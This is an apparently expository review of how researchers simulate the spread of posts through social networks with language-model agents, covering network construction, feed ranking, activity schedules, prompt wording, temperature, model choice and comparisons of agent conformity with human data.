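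To build a Barabási–Albert network, the program starts with a few accounts and adds the others one at a time. Each new account links to *m* existing accounts, and the chance that it picks a given account is proportional to the number of links that account already has. An account with 40 links is therefore ten times as likely to be picked as one with 4, and accounts that gain an early lead grow into hubs. If *m* is 5, the average is again about ten links, but about 32 of the 1,000 accounts have 30 or more, and about three have 100 or more. Researchers call such a network scale-free because the number of links per account has no typical size.

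The Barabási–Albert network is a common default and usually the more realistic of the two, because real platforms have hubs. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) uses a typical small set-up, with 100 agents and *m* = 3. The random network is still useful as a control, because if a result also appears there with the same number of links, hubs can't be the cause. Yang and colleagues say that their million-user network keeps the scale-free character of real ones. It has hubs, but their rule gives core users with the same topic about equal followings and leaves few accounts with mid-sized followings.

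Both standard methods also lack features that affect how information spreads. Their links run both ways, but on X a celebrity doesn't follow most fans back, so a simulation of X needs a version with directed links. The methods also produce few tight groups in which a user's contacts know one another, and they don't reproduce homophily, the tendency of like-minded people to connect. To add homophily, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues first use a program that draws the network on a flat surface with linked accounts near each other. They then order the accounts from left to right and the agents by opinion, and assign each agent to the account with the same rank, so that neighbours in the network tend to agree.

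Agents can also choose their own contacts. In one experiment, language-model agents picked friends from a list of names and friend counts, and hubs emerged. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) objects that people rarely meet others as just a name and a number. In its redesigned version, agents talk to each other without ever seeing the counts, and the number of friends per agent still varies widely.

The choice of network matters more for some outcomes than for others. In 595 runs with varied settings, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues found that the language model affected the results more than the shape of the network did. They measured changes in opinion and how artificial the posts looked, but not the size of cascades. The number of links can determine how far information spreads, as the re-run of the Smallville party showed.

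### The feed

The simplest feed shows the latest posts from followed accounts. It doesn't require guessing a company's secret ranking formula, but it leaves out a large part of how people find posts today, so most simulators add posts from strangers. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), an agent gets up to 100 posts, half from accounts it follows and half from randomly chosen others.

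OASIS chooses strangers' posts less randomly. It gives each pair of post and user a score:

$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{271.8 - \text{age}}{100}\right) \times \max\bigl(1, \log_{1000}(\text{followers}+1)\bigr) \times \text{similarity}$$

The first factor is 1 for a new post and falls to one half when the post is 107 time units old. The second is 1 for authors with up to 999 followers and about 2 for an author with a million. For the third, a language model called TwHIN-BERT converts the post into one vector and the user's profile and recent posts into another, and the program measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. If the texts match equally well, a 107-unit-old post by an author with a million followers therefore gets about the same score as a new post by an author with up to 999. The formula suits only short runs, because the first factor becomes negative once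 a post is more than 171.8 units old, so that a better match lowers the score, and it is undefined after 271.8 units.

The Reddit version ranks posts by a "hot score", which Reddit once published:

$$h = \log_{10}\bigl(\max(|u-d|,1)\bigr) + \text{sign}(u-d)\cdot\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

Here *u* and *d* are the numbers of likes and dislikes, *t* is the time of posting in seconds, and *t*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed date in December 2005. The sign is 1 if likes outnumber dislikes, −1 if dislikes outnumber likes, and 0 if they are equal. Suppose one post appeared at 8:00 and has 100 more likes than dislikes, while another appeared at 20:30 and has 10 more. The logarithms are 2 and 1, which puts the older post one point ahead, but the newer post gains a point for appearing 12.5 hours, or 45,000 seconds, later, so they tie. The first 10 net likes add one point to a post's score, and the next 90 add one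 more. A post with 1,000 more likes than dislikes would tie with the one that has 10 more if it were 25 hours older.

The sign has a drastic effect around zero. In August 2024, when the time term was about 13,000, a post with one net like scored about 13,000, a post with no votes scored 0, and a post with one net dislike scored about −13,000. An experimenter who gives a post an early dislike also pushes it below almost everything else. If the post then does badly, the agents may have followed the crowd, or they may never have seen it.

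Ranking may also matter less in a simulation than on the real site. In the Reddit experiment that Yang and colleagues compared with human data, the recommender kept the top 300 posts and each active agent read one of them at random, regardless of its rank within the 300. Real users look mostly at the posts near the top.

In simulators that show a ranked list, a post's position can affect how often agents engage with it. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), moving news to the top of the feed made agents engage with it more than four times as often as two other ways of promoting it did. People also favour the top of a feed, but a language model gets the whole feed as one text and may react to a post's position in that text. To tell these effects apart, a researcher could show agents the same posts in shuffled order in the prompt.

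The other posts in the feed also matter, because they compete with the one under study. Yang and colleagues simulated two rumours ten times each, and the runs were more stable for the rumour with no competing posts. The curves for the other rumour, which circulated alongside 33 other posts, diverged, although six of the ten stayed fairly close together.

A limit on how many actions agents can take per step may completely hide the effect of the feed. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares a chronological feed with two recommenders, one modelled on OASIS. At first, all three produced about the same activity because agents were using nearly all the actions allowed. Further tests with different limits showed that a ranked feed could increase activity.

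### What the recommender adds

When Yang and colleagues switched off the recommender for 28 rumours, most cascades soon ended, so posts evidently need a route beyond follow links. The quality of the recommender's matching also mattered. On the same rumours, TwHIN-BERT, trained on seven billion tweets, and ordinary BERT both gave much smaller errors in cascade size than a small general-purpose model. In one example, TwHIN-BERT linked Barry Allen to his superhero identity, the Flash, but ordinary BERT did not.

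Removing the recommender also removes many of the posts that agents see, so this test can't show whether a rumour keeps spreading because posts are well matched to agents or because agents see more posts. MIDSim allows a finer test because it separates the two routes.

Its social stream contains recent posts from followed accounts and notifications of replies, comments and mentions. If an agent has more than ten notifications, the program picks a sample of them. The algorithmic stream contains recommended posts and search results. A language model ranks the recommendations by the user's interests and the quality of the post. An agent gets between one and five recommendations per step, with an average between about 1.3 and 1.9 under the published settings. It searches only when it needs more information to decide. Each stream has its own probability of reaching an active agent, so the researcher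 can weaken one without changing the other. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) names two other simulators that combine the two routes, Unicoon and PolicySim.

Liu and colleagues simulated the spread of one story, a reviewer leak at the machine-learning conference ICLR, on Weibo, RedNote and X. They predicted its total volume on each platform to within 2 to 7 per cent on average. Using both the social and algorithmic streams gave the smallest errors on all three platforms. With only one stream, the social stream did better on Weibo and the algorithmic stream did better on RedNote and X. Replacing interest-based recommendations with popular or random posts increased the errors, which suggests that matching posts to users' interests contributes something beyond exposure.

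In the X runs, the probability of seeing posts from followed accounts was 0.055, while the probability of getting recommendations was 1. With the first probability so low, a simulation that relies only on posts from followed accounts will spread a story too little, so this result is weak evidence that follow links matter little on X. RedNote's result may likewise reflect the sparse network in the sample. A single story about a research conference also can't show how gossip or election news would spread.

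### The clock

OASIS calculates a user's activation probability for each hour of the day from their posting history. It divides the number of posts the user made in that hour by the number the most active user made. If Eva made 4 posts between 8 and 9 p.m. and the most active user made 10, her probability for that hour is 0.4. This probability applies to each three-minute step, so she is active in 8 of the hour's 20 steps on average.

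Dividing by the busiest user's count for each hour preserves the differences between users but distorts the daily rhythm. If Eva made one post between 4 and 5 a.m. and the busiest user made two, her probability for that hour is 0.5, so she is more active then than in the evening. This matters little in the rumour replays, which last 150 minutes. A simulation of several days should instead divide by one number for the whole day, so that activity falls at night.

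The data behind the profiles are also limited. Yang and colleagues collected posts mainly from the hour before and the two hours after the time of the original post, on each of three days. This covers the simulated period but little of the rest of the day.

On real platforms, a few accounts write most of the posts. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues reproduce this with a Zipfian scheme. In its simplest form, the second most active account acts half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Among 1,000 accounts, the top ten would then account for 39 per cent of all activity and the top hundred for 69 per cent. MIDSim flattens the differences by taking the logarithm of each user's past activity: an account with 10,000 posts gets only about twice the activity level of one with 100. The million-user run in OASIS has just two levels, 0.1 for core users and 0.01 for everyone else.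 Small studies often skip the matter and give every agent the same value, such as the 0.4 in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*

The right scheme depends partly on what counts as activity. Posting histories don't record people who read without writing. In the scheme of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, ten agents are active per step, and nine of them only read. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* also uses a random number to decide whether an active agent posts, reshares or follows, and the language model only writes the text. In such a design, the size of a cascade is almost no evidence of what the model would choose to share.

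Researchers also have to match steps to real time. OASIS fixes the step at three minutes. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues estimate the elapsed time from the number of messages. Real users in their data wrote an average of 24.3 messages a month, so 2,500 messages among 1,024 agents correspond to about 75 hours. MIDSim makes each step longer than the last, because most reactions to a story come early. Its eight steps cover 24 units of time, and each is about five times as long as the one before. If the units are hours, the first four steps together last less than two and a half minutes and the eighth lasts 19 hours. The short steps capture the initial burst in detail, but agents can't respond to each other's reactions within the 19-hour step.

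When Yang and colleagues set every agent's probability of acting to 1, the simulation fit real cascades less well, which they attribute to agents acting far too often. This shows that the overall level of activity matters, but not that each user needs a personal profile. Testing that would require giving all users the same probability, chosen to keep the total number of actions unchanged.

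## Prompting the agents, and where their reactions differ from people's

Once the program has activated an account and chosen the posts it will see, the agent's reaction depends on the prompt and the model. Small changes to either can multiply the number of reshares. In studies that compared agents with people, the agents usually went along with the majority more readily, and their reactions varied less.

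### An example prompt

Most simulators build their prompts from the same parts. Here is an invented one for Eva, the user from the earlier cascade:

```
TASK
You are Eva, a user of a short-post platform. Below are your profile,
your recent activity and the posts now in your feed. Decide what Eva
would do next.

PROFILE
Age 41. Nurse at a city hospital, drives to work. Interested in local
news, running and cooking. Votes, but rarely posts about politics.
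Past posts: "Night shift over. Coffee first, then sleep."
            "Does anyone know why the 14 bus was cancelled?"

MEMORY (latest last)
07:40  Liked Ben's post about road works.
12:15  Read a post saying the hospital will close. Did nothing.
18:50  Liked Gus's running photo.

FEED
[17] Ben reshared Ana: "The river bridge closes on Monday for six weeks."
     42 likes, 11 reshares
[23] City Kitchen: "Five soups for a cold week."
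     310 likes, 56 reshares
[31] Mia: "They are closing the bridge to sell the land. Wake up!"
     3 likes, 0 reshares

ACTIONS
do_nothing
like     when you enjoy or agree with a post
repost   when you want your followers to see a post
quote    the same, with a comment of your own
People scroll past most of the posts they see.

OUTPUT
Give a reason of at most 25 words, then one action. Return only JSON:
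{"reason": "...", "action": "...", "post_id": ..., "text": "..."}
```

The program fills in the profile, memory and feed anew for each call. The rest is the same for every agent.

### The stated goal and the stated norm

The model is asked what Eva would do. In OASIS, Yang and colleagues similarly asked for actions consistent with the agent's self-description and personality. Baumann and Starnini instead asked for the choice that a user trying to maximize engagement would make. That instruction probably favours posts that are already popular, whatever the persona, so it suits a study of attention-seeking accounts better than one of ordinary readers.

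The line "People scroll past most of the posts they see" is a descriptive norm, a statement about what others usually do. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how much such statements matter. They built 558 agents from the profiles and follow links of real Weibo users and ran them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in a simulator based on OASIS. The runs started from 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek and covered one day in three-minute steps.

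One version of the prompt gave no norm. A second described liking as typical (about 80 per cent likes, 15 per cent reposts and 5 per cent quotes), and a third described reposting as typical (about 90 per cent reposts and 10 per cent quotes). None of them indicated how often people react at all. The table gives the share of posts that drew each reaction, as a range over four feed lengths:

| Norm in the prompt | Like | Repost | Quote |
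|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1–9.5% | under 0.2% | 0.7–4.2% |
| Liking is typical | 14.5–24.8% | under 0.2% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Reposting is typical | 0.1–2.9% | 1.6–5.5% | 0.3–1.1% |

Describing reposting as typical raised the repost rate at least eightfold. Total resharing rose by less, because quotes, which also pass a post on, became rarer. Likes made up 93 to 97 per cent of all reactions when the prompt gave 80 per cent, and reposts made up 62 to 83 per cent when another prompt gave 90, so the agents didn't simply copy the stated percentages.

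Peng and colleagues recommend always including a version without a norm, but they add that even this version is not a neutral control, because a prompt that lists "repost" as an action, with a line on when to use it, already influences the choice. They also compared the agents with theories of engagement, not with the reactions of the real Weibo users, so the table can't show which wording is most realistic. A researcher who needs a realistic rate of resharing has to adjust the wording until the rate fits real data, and then test the simulation on other data.

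### Feed length and like counts

Peng and colleagues also varied the number of posts in the prompt. Each agent got 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts, three of them from followed accounts and the rest recommended. Without a norm, the odds that an agent reacted to a given post fell steadily as the number of posts rose, and with 33 posts they were 0.27 times as high as with 7. Peng and colleagues see this as consistent with theories of limited attention, in which people become more selective as more posts compete for their attention.

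However, the number of reactions per visit can rise even as these per-post rates fall. Under the prompt that described liking as typical, agents shown about 7 posts reacted to 27 per cent of them, or about two. With 33 posts, they liked at least 14.5 per cent, or nearly five. A longer feed therefore has opposing effects on the spread of a single post, since more agents see it but a smaller share of them react.

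The likes and reshares a post already had strongly predicted further reactions. The odds of another reaction were about a hundred times higher for each unit on a logarithmic scale of earlier reactions. But the counts arose during the run and were not randomly assigned. A post that appeals to one agent will probably appeal to the next, especially when both use the same model. Much of this link might therefore remain even if the prompt hid the counts. To isolate the effect of the counts, a researcher has to show the same post with different counts.

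The prompt's wording and the feed length also interact. In the runs where the prompt described reposting as typical, agents with long feeds reacted to very popular posts more often than agents with short feeds did, which reverses the usual pattern. Changing the wording after tuning the feed length can therefore undo the tuning.

### Memory

The agents in this experiment remembered their eight latest interactions. Peng and colleagues held this number fixed, so their results can't show whether remembering three or thirty would have changed anything. A longer memory makes each call to the model more expensive and fills the prompt with more of the model's own earlier output, which it may imitate.

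There is better evidence on how the memory's contents affect the agents. In their 595 runs, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues asked the agents for their opinion on a divisive question every 250 steps. In some runs, they added the question and the agent's answer to its later prompts, and the agents then wrote about little else. A classifier trained to distinguish simulated threads from real ones was right 98.4 per cent of the time in those runs, compared with 94.3 per cent when the answers were left out of the prompt.

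Seeing their own survey answers also affected agents' opinions, though not in every model. Among agents on a Qwen model, agreement on the survey question fell clearly over the run when they couldn't see their answers and hardly at all when they could. Seeing the answers made no difference among agents on Minitaur, a version of Llama trained to imitate human choices in psychology experiments. In networks of at least 1,024 agents, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues found that agents that changed their opinion were also more likely to adopt the majority view if they could see their own answers. They found no clear effect in networks of 64 or 256 agents. A survey during a run should therefore be kept out of the agents' memory, because it can otherwise change the opinions it is meant to measure.

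### Reasoning before acting

Eva's prompt has the agent give its reason before its action, as OASIS does. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a reason written after the action can only justify it, not influence it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, went further and prescribed the steps of the agents' reasoning, which they took from social information processing, a psychological theory of how people interpret a situation and choose a response. Before acting, an agent wrote five sentences of at most fifteen words each, on whether it needed more information, how it understood the discussion, what its goal was, which responses seemed appropriate, and whether the chosen response would move the conversation forward. The agents also had a new type of memory that stored general social knowledge separately from past interactions.

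To test this, Zhang and colleagues simulated three real Reddit discussions and compared the agents with the people who had taken part. The first three rows of the table are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect match. The last two rows are gaps between simulated and real attitudes, so lower is better.

| Average over three discussions | Ordinary agents | With new reasoning and memory |
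|---|---|---|
| Stance (support, neutral, oppose) | 0.626 | 0.745 |
| Type of comment | 0.721 | 0.888 |
| Emotion | 0.613 | 0.697 |
| Gap in average attitude | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| Gap in the spread of attitudes | 0.087 | 0.082 |

The remedy was tested against human data, and most of the scores improved. But the test used the same three discussions in which the problem had been found, and new ones would have been more convincing. Reasoning and memory were also changed together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The variety of attitudes, which had been too low among the ordinary agents, barely improved.

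The wording of the new prompt may explain this last result. It tells agents to be courteous and avoid quarrels, and it limits their goals to expressing, engaging or building consensus. These instructions don't fit a furious Reddit user. The test also didn't measure the size or depth of cascades, so it provides no evidence that five sentences of reasoning would improve forecasts of how far a post spreads.

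### Temperature, and asking for a probability

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one at random. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. If an answer has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* it has

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 an agent reposts with probability 5 per cent and otherwise does nothing. The probability drops to 0.7 per cent at temperature 0.6 and rises to 12 per cent at 1.5. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most likely answer, so the agent never reposts. Most people who see a post don't reshare it, so a low temperature suppresses the reposts that a cascade depends on.

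The calculation is exact only for one-word answers. If the model writes a reason first, the temperature also changes the reason, and the effect is hard to predict. Peng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 in all their runs, so the near absence of reposts without a norm may partly reflect this setting. Anyone who reuses a published prompt at a different temperature should check the resharing rate again.

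A researcher can avoid some of this by asking how likely Eva is to repost, from 0 to 100, and having the program draw a random number to decide whether she does. One call then gives a probability instead of the single yes or no that an action prompt gives. If 1,000 agents each have a 4 per cent chance of reposting, this method produces about 40 reposts, while an action prompt at temperature 0 produces none. However, the model generates the probability as text, so it may not match how often the model would select the repost action. A model might output "30" for a post that it would repost in 2 of 100 calls.

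With open models, the program can also read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, provided that the answer begins with one of these words. To check whether the methods agree, a researcher can take a few dozen pairs of agents and posts, run the action prompt a hundred times for each pair, and compare the frequencies with the stated numbers. The test takes little compute, but its result holds only for the model and wording used.

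### Which model

In the runs by Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, the choice of model explained 27 per cent of the variation in how easily the classifier recognised the threads as artificial, more than any of the six other settings. The survey answers in the prompt explained 26 per cent. The model also explained the most variation in how agreement among agents changed, but only 9 per cent. A single account that posted biased news, placed at the best-connected point of the network, had no measurable effect on either outcome.

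The choice of model could change the direction of the result. With Minitaur, agreement fell in 83 per cent of the runs. With Gemma, a small model from Google, it fell in only 36 per cent and rose slightly on average. A researcher asking whether discussion divides people could have reached either answer, depending on the model. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may come from the starting point, since agreement among the Minitaur agents began higher and had more room to fall.

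Agents on a Qwen model trained on social media posts changed their opinions almost four times as often as agents on the same model without this training. The classifier recognised threads as machine-written practically every time without the training and 95 per cent of the time with it. The training therefore made the writing a little more human, but there were no human data on opinions, so the more frequent opinion changes aren't necessarily more realistic.

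### The model against the persona

Researchers usually run all agents on one model and rely on the personas to make them different. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, tested how much the persona contributes when a network mixes models. They used five open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters and took personas from accounts on Moltbook, a network for AI agents. Each persona consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. Between runs, they rotated the personas among the models.

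Agents running on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, attracted the most comments. They ranked first in 94 per cent of the two-model and three-model runs that included them, and on average received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. Agents running on Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral, attracted the fewest. The same persona received 8.9 comments per post when run on Magistral and 11.5 when run on gpt-oss.

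To see which models' agents comment on which, Roytburg and Ippolito divide the observed share of comments from one model's agents to another's by the share expected if agents commented at random, and subtract 1:

$$H = \frac{\text{observed share}}{\text{expected share}} - 1$$

Averaged over all five models as sources, *H* was +0.39 for posts by gpt-oss agents, or 39 per cent more comments than chance. They then calculated how much of the variation in comments per post the model and the persona each explained. The "new data" columns show how well each predicted posts that had played no part in the fit:

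| Models in the network | Model | Persona | Model, new data | Persona, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 7% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 15% | 3% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 32% | −7% |

A negative value means that the persona was a worse predictor than the overall average. The model's share grows with each model added, and Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model's influence may dominate in large mixed networks.

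The paper's robustness check makes this less certain. When all runs with GLM-4 were left out, the model explained only 2.3 per cent in two-model networks and the persona 13.3 per cent. In three-model networks without gpt-oss, the two explained about the same amount. Every four-model run used the same four models, including gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and the least popular. This could explain part of the jump to 31.7 per cent, even if variety in models has no general effect.

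The experiment also measured how others responded to an agent's posts, and those responses depend heavily on writing style. A classifier using only vocabulary could identify the model behind an agent 92 per cent of the time and the persona 33 per cent of the time. These figures don't show whether the model also outweighs the persona when an agent decides what to reshare. Studies that mix models should rotate them, as Roytburg and Ippolito did, because if all conservative personas ran on one model and all liberal ones on another, a difference in style would look like a difference in politics.

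### Piling on after a dislike

The best-known comparison between agents and people on a simulated platform repeats a randomized experiment on how earlier votes influence later ones, which Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published in 2013. Yang and colleagues ran their version in OASIS with 3,600 agents and real Reddit comments from March 2023. They randomly assigned each comment to start with one like, one dislike or no votes. The agents could see each comment's score and could not take back a vote.

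Comments that started with a dislike ended up with lower scores among agents than among people. After a first like, the scores were similar. Yang and colleagues describe the gap as a stronger herd effect among agents, and suggest that people think more critically than agents do.

In the published settings, one in ten agents was active in each of the 40 steps and read one post, which makes about 14,400 readings. A controlled account published 200 posts per step, or 8,000 in total, so each post had fewer than two readers on average. The low scores therefore reflect how the first one or two readers reacted to a score of −1, and can't come from a long chain of agents copying one another. Yang and colleagues' description also covers both further dislikes and missing likes, and only the dislikes would be piling on in the usual sense.

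The human votes came from a study done ten years earlier on different comments, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with herding. The agents also ran on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. Repeating the experiment with a current model, on comments that people have voted on, would be more informative.

In a second experiment, the posts were false statements, such as a claim that the Battle of France took place in Seattle, and a language model rated how strongly the agents' comments disagreed. With 100 agents, the first vote made no visible difference. With 10,000, posts that started with a dislike attracted more disagreement, while a first like still had no effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that herding grows with the number of agents. But the run with 100 agents produced only about 14 comments per step, or around five per group, so it could easily have missed an effect of the same size.

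The ranking could also have interfered here, because the dislikes were on the posts themselves and a Reddit-style feed puts disliked posts at the bottom. In the largest run, 3,000 new posts appeared per step and the recommender kept 5,000 posts. By the third step, posts from the other two groups could have filled all 5,000 places. The comments on disliked posts may therefore come mostly from the first few minutes after each post appeared.

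In a simulated cascade, this bias would give early reactions too much influence. A post would fail if its first reader happened to dislike it, although among people it might have recovered. Showing agents the number of likes but not dislikes would remove what triggers the bias, but it would also leave out something that Reddit users see.

### Giving way to others sooner than people do

Researchers can compare people and models more directly by asking both the same questions. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues, from the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest, published such a comparison in *npj Complexity* in November 2026. The Russian newspaper Век reports in *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026) that they used two earlier studies of human decisions. In one, 277 people judged energy policies after learning what share of others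 supported them. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a messaging app, knowing how many of their acquaintances already used it.

Five language models then got similar tasks. Overall, they needed fewer examples of others making a choice than people did before making it themselves, which corresponds to lower thresholds in the linear threshold model.

The researchers next simulated how a behaviour would spread through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers as AI agents replaced a growing share of the people. Across 155,520 variants of the simulation, the behaviour spread more widely when there were more agents, and even a fairly small share of agents could raise the final number of adopters. The researchers calculated these results from questionnaire answers and did not put any agents into a real network.

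Because the questions matched, this is stronger evidence of a general difference than the Reddit experiment. However, resharing a post is a smaller commitment than changing one's messaging app, so the gap may be a different size for resharing. The two studies' results also partly conflict, since the OASIS agents reacted to a first like much as people did. Susceptibility evidently depends on the model, the task and the kind of signal.

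If agents' thresholds for sharing are too low, posts spread too widely once several contacts have shared them. Other errors can hide this. For example, if the feed also reaches too few users, the final size of a cascade may look right even though both the feed and the agents are modeled incorrectly.

### Reactions that are too much alike

Zhang and colleagues also gave a questionnaire to 200 volunteers and 200 agents. It described everyday slights, such as learning that a close friend had invited everyone but you to a party, and asked how angry the respondent would be, whether they would want revenge and whether they would forgive. People used the whole scale from 1 to 5, while the agents' answers covered a narrower range, with few extremes.

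Each agent's answers were also unusually consistent. The inclination to threaten the other person correlated strongly with the inclination to hurt them (0.86), whereas among people most answers were only weakly correlated. It seems that the mood the model generated for a character determined all the character's other answers.

With the new reasoning scheme, the answers moved closer to those of 100 human participants. Zhang and colleagues report gains of between 50 and 77 per cent, depending on the statistic, but each figure is for the single question that improved most.

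A lack of extremes matters for cascades because a few unusually keen users can do much of the sharing. Suppose 1,000 people see a post, and 50 of them are so angry that they are certain to share it. A simulation in which every agent has a 5 per cent chance of sharing also produces about 50 sharers, so the first wave looks right. But the angry users may follow one another, so the post next reaches the people most likely to pass it on. This can't happen if all agents are equally likely to share, and the later waves will be too small. Comparing only the average resharing rate with human data won't reveal the problem, so the researcher also has to compare how much the rate varies between users.

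### Networks with only AI accounts

Moltbook and Chirper, public social networks whose users are AI agents, show how agents pass content on when no researcher controls the feed. On Moltbook, which resembles Reddit, only agents can post, comment and vote, though people run the agents on their own machines and choose the models. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analyses three weeks of Moltbook activity from January and February 2026, covering 90,704 agents and 2.73 million interactions. Of these agents, 93.5 per cent belonged to a barely active group at the edge of the network.

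Yee and Koh found 10,323 cascades, many of them small and a few very large. They identified cascades by wording rather than by reshares. They counted posts by at least two agents as a cascade if the posts had a phrase of two to five words in common, and treated the earliest post as the source. But two agents may use the same phrase because they run on the same model or discuss the same topic. The method also yields about 8.6 million "adoptions", three times the number of interactions in the data, so a single post often counts towards several cascades. The sizes therefore can't be compared with those of cascades on X.

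Yee and Koh also examined whether agents become more likely to use a phrase after seeing it repeatedly. One of their models, a logistic regression, gives a chance of 0.8 per cent with no exposure, 3.2 per cent after five exposures and 8.8 per cent after ten. Each of the first ten exposures adds more to the chance than the one before, which looks more like repetition reinforcing itself than the levelling off that Yee and Koh describe. The curve does level off later, and the chance peaks at about 22 exposures.

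Their second model, which estimates how soon an agent adopts a phrase, gives the opposite result. Each further exposure is associated with a 47 per cent lower rate of adoption. Both results could arise without agents influencing one another. Common phrases have many exposures and many users anyway, which would explain the first result. The second could arise because agents that still haven't used a phrase after many exposures may write about other things. To test whether exposure influences adoption, someone would have to vary it at random, as Muchnik and his colleagues did with votes.

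The data also don't record which model runs each agent. The choice of model strongly affected engagement in Roytburg and Ippolito's experiments, so a phrase that appears to spread across Moltbook could be one that a popular model tends to produce, with thousands of accounts generating it independently. The same problem could arise in simulations that run every agent on a single model, but there researchers can test for it by repeating the run without follow links or recommendations and counting how many agents still produce the phrase.

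## Predicting a cascade from one agent's measured responses

Nobody controls what an agent on Moltbook has seen before it repeats a phrase, but in a simulation the researcher specifies this in the prompt and can send the same prompt hundreds of times to measure the agent's responses. Baumann and Starnini tested whether such measurements on a single agent can predict how far a post spreads through a whole network. For their very simple agents, the measurements mostly could, but only if they recorded both how many accounts the agent follows and how many of those accounts had shared the post.

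### The response function

The quantity they measured is the response function, the chance that one sharing decision comes out as yes:

$$f(m,k) = P(\text{YES} \mid m \text{ of the } k \text{ accounts the agent follows have shared})$$

The agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.3. For each post and each pair of *m* and *k*, Baumann and Starnini sent the prompt 200 times and took the fraction of YES answers as *f*. The standard error of *f* is therefore at most 0.035. If the model's output gave no position, they repeated the query, and after five such outputs in a row they drew YES or NO at random. They covered 147 values of *k* between 1 and 155, including every number of contacts that occurs in their networks.

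The four posts were short political statements. The table gives the chance of sharing when a single contact has shared, and the fraction of 20 contacts that must have shared before the chance reaches one half:

| Post | *f*(1,2) | *f*(1,3) | Fraction needed at *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.00 | 0.82 | 28% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.69 | 0.23 | 32% |
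| "Migration must be limited." | 0.41 | 0.20 | 29% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.04 | 0.02 | 34% |

Responses to the posts differ greatly when an agent has two or three contacts but hardly at all when it has 20. With two or three contacts, changing "limited" to "stopped" reduces the response to a single sharer to a tenth of its value. Baumann and Starnini did not test other wordings of the gun post, so its high values may come from its wording rather than its topic.

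### Why the fraction is not enough

Many models of spread assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have acted. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, defended this as natural, because each signal counts for less when a person receives more of them. Under this rule, an agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts and an agent with 20 among 100 should behave alike. In the measurements, the first agent shared with a probability of at most 0.01, while the second shared with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

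The chance of sharing reached one half at about 6 or 7 sharers for an agent with 20 contacts, 9 to 15 for one with 50, and 12 to 18 for one with 152. Agents with more contacts therefore needed more sharers but a smaller fraction of their contacts, so neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction describes them.

Baumann and Starnini see this as consistent with earlier work on groups in which every agent sees all the others. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had agents choose between two arbitrary opinions and found that most models followed the majority less strongly in larger groups. The two results agree only partly, because a weaker pull towards the majority moves an agent's choice closer to 50/50 and so can't explain a 0.94 probability of sharing when only a fifth of the contacts have shared. An agent told to maximize engagement may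 treat 20 supporters as a large audience.

The effect of group size also depends on the model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the majority's influence stayed stable or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. The way *f* changes with *k* in mistral:7b therefore can't be used to predict how it changes in other models.

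### When a small seed grows

On a sparse random network, two contacts of the same agent are rarely linked to each other. If the seed is small, almost every agent the post reaches early on has exactly one sharing contact, so only *f*(1,*k*) matters at first.

Suppose an agent has just shared, and follow one of its links to a contact. An agent with six links is six times as likely to be at the end of that link as an agent with one. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the fraction of agents with *k* contacts and *z* is the average number of contacts, the chance of arriving at an agent with *k* contacts is therefore *kp<sub>k</sub>*/*z*. This agent shares with probability *f*(1,*k*), and if it does, the post reaches its *k* − 1 other contacts. On average, one exposure therefore leads to

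$$R = \sum_k \frac{k\,p_k}{z}\,(k-1)\,f(1,k)$$

new exposures. If *R* is above 1, each round of exposures is larger than the one before, and even a tiny seed can spread through much of the network. If *R* is below 1, the chains die out. Watts derived this growth condition for agents with fixed thresholds, where *f*(1,*k*) becomes the fraction of agents that a single sharing contact can tip.

We can estimate *R* quickly by assuming that *f*(1,*k*) is the same number *c* for every agent. In an Erdős–Rényi network, the rest of the sum equals *z*, so *R* = *cz*. With two contacts on average and *f*(1,3) as the value of *c*, *R* is 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 for the gun post, 0.46 for the police post, and 0.40 and 0.04 for the two migration posts. By this estimate, the gun post would grow into a cascade from any small seed and the others would not.

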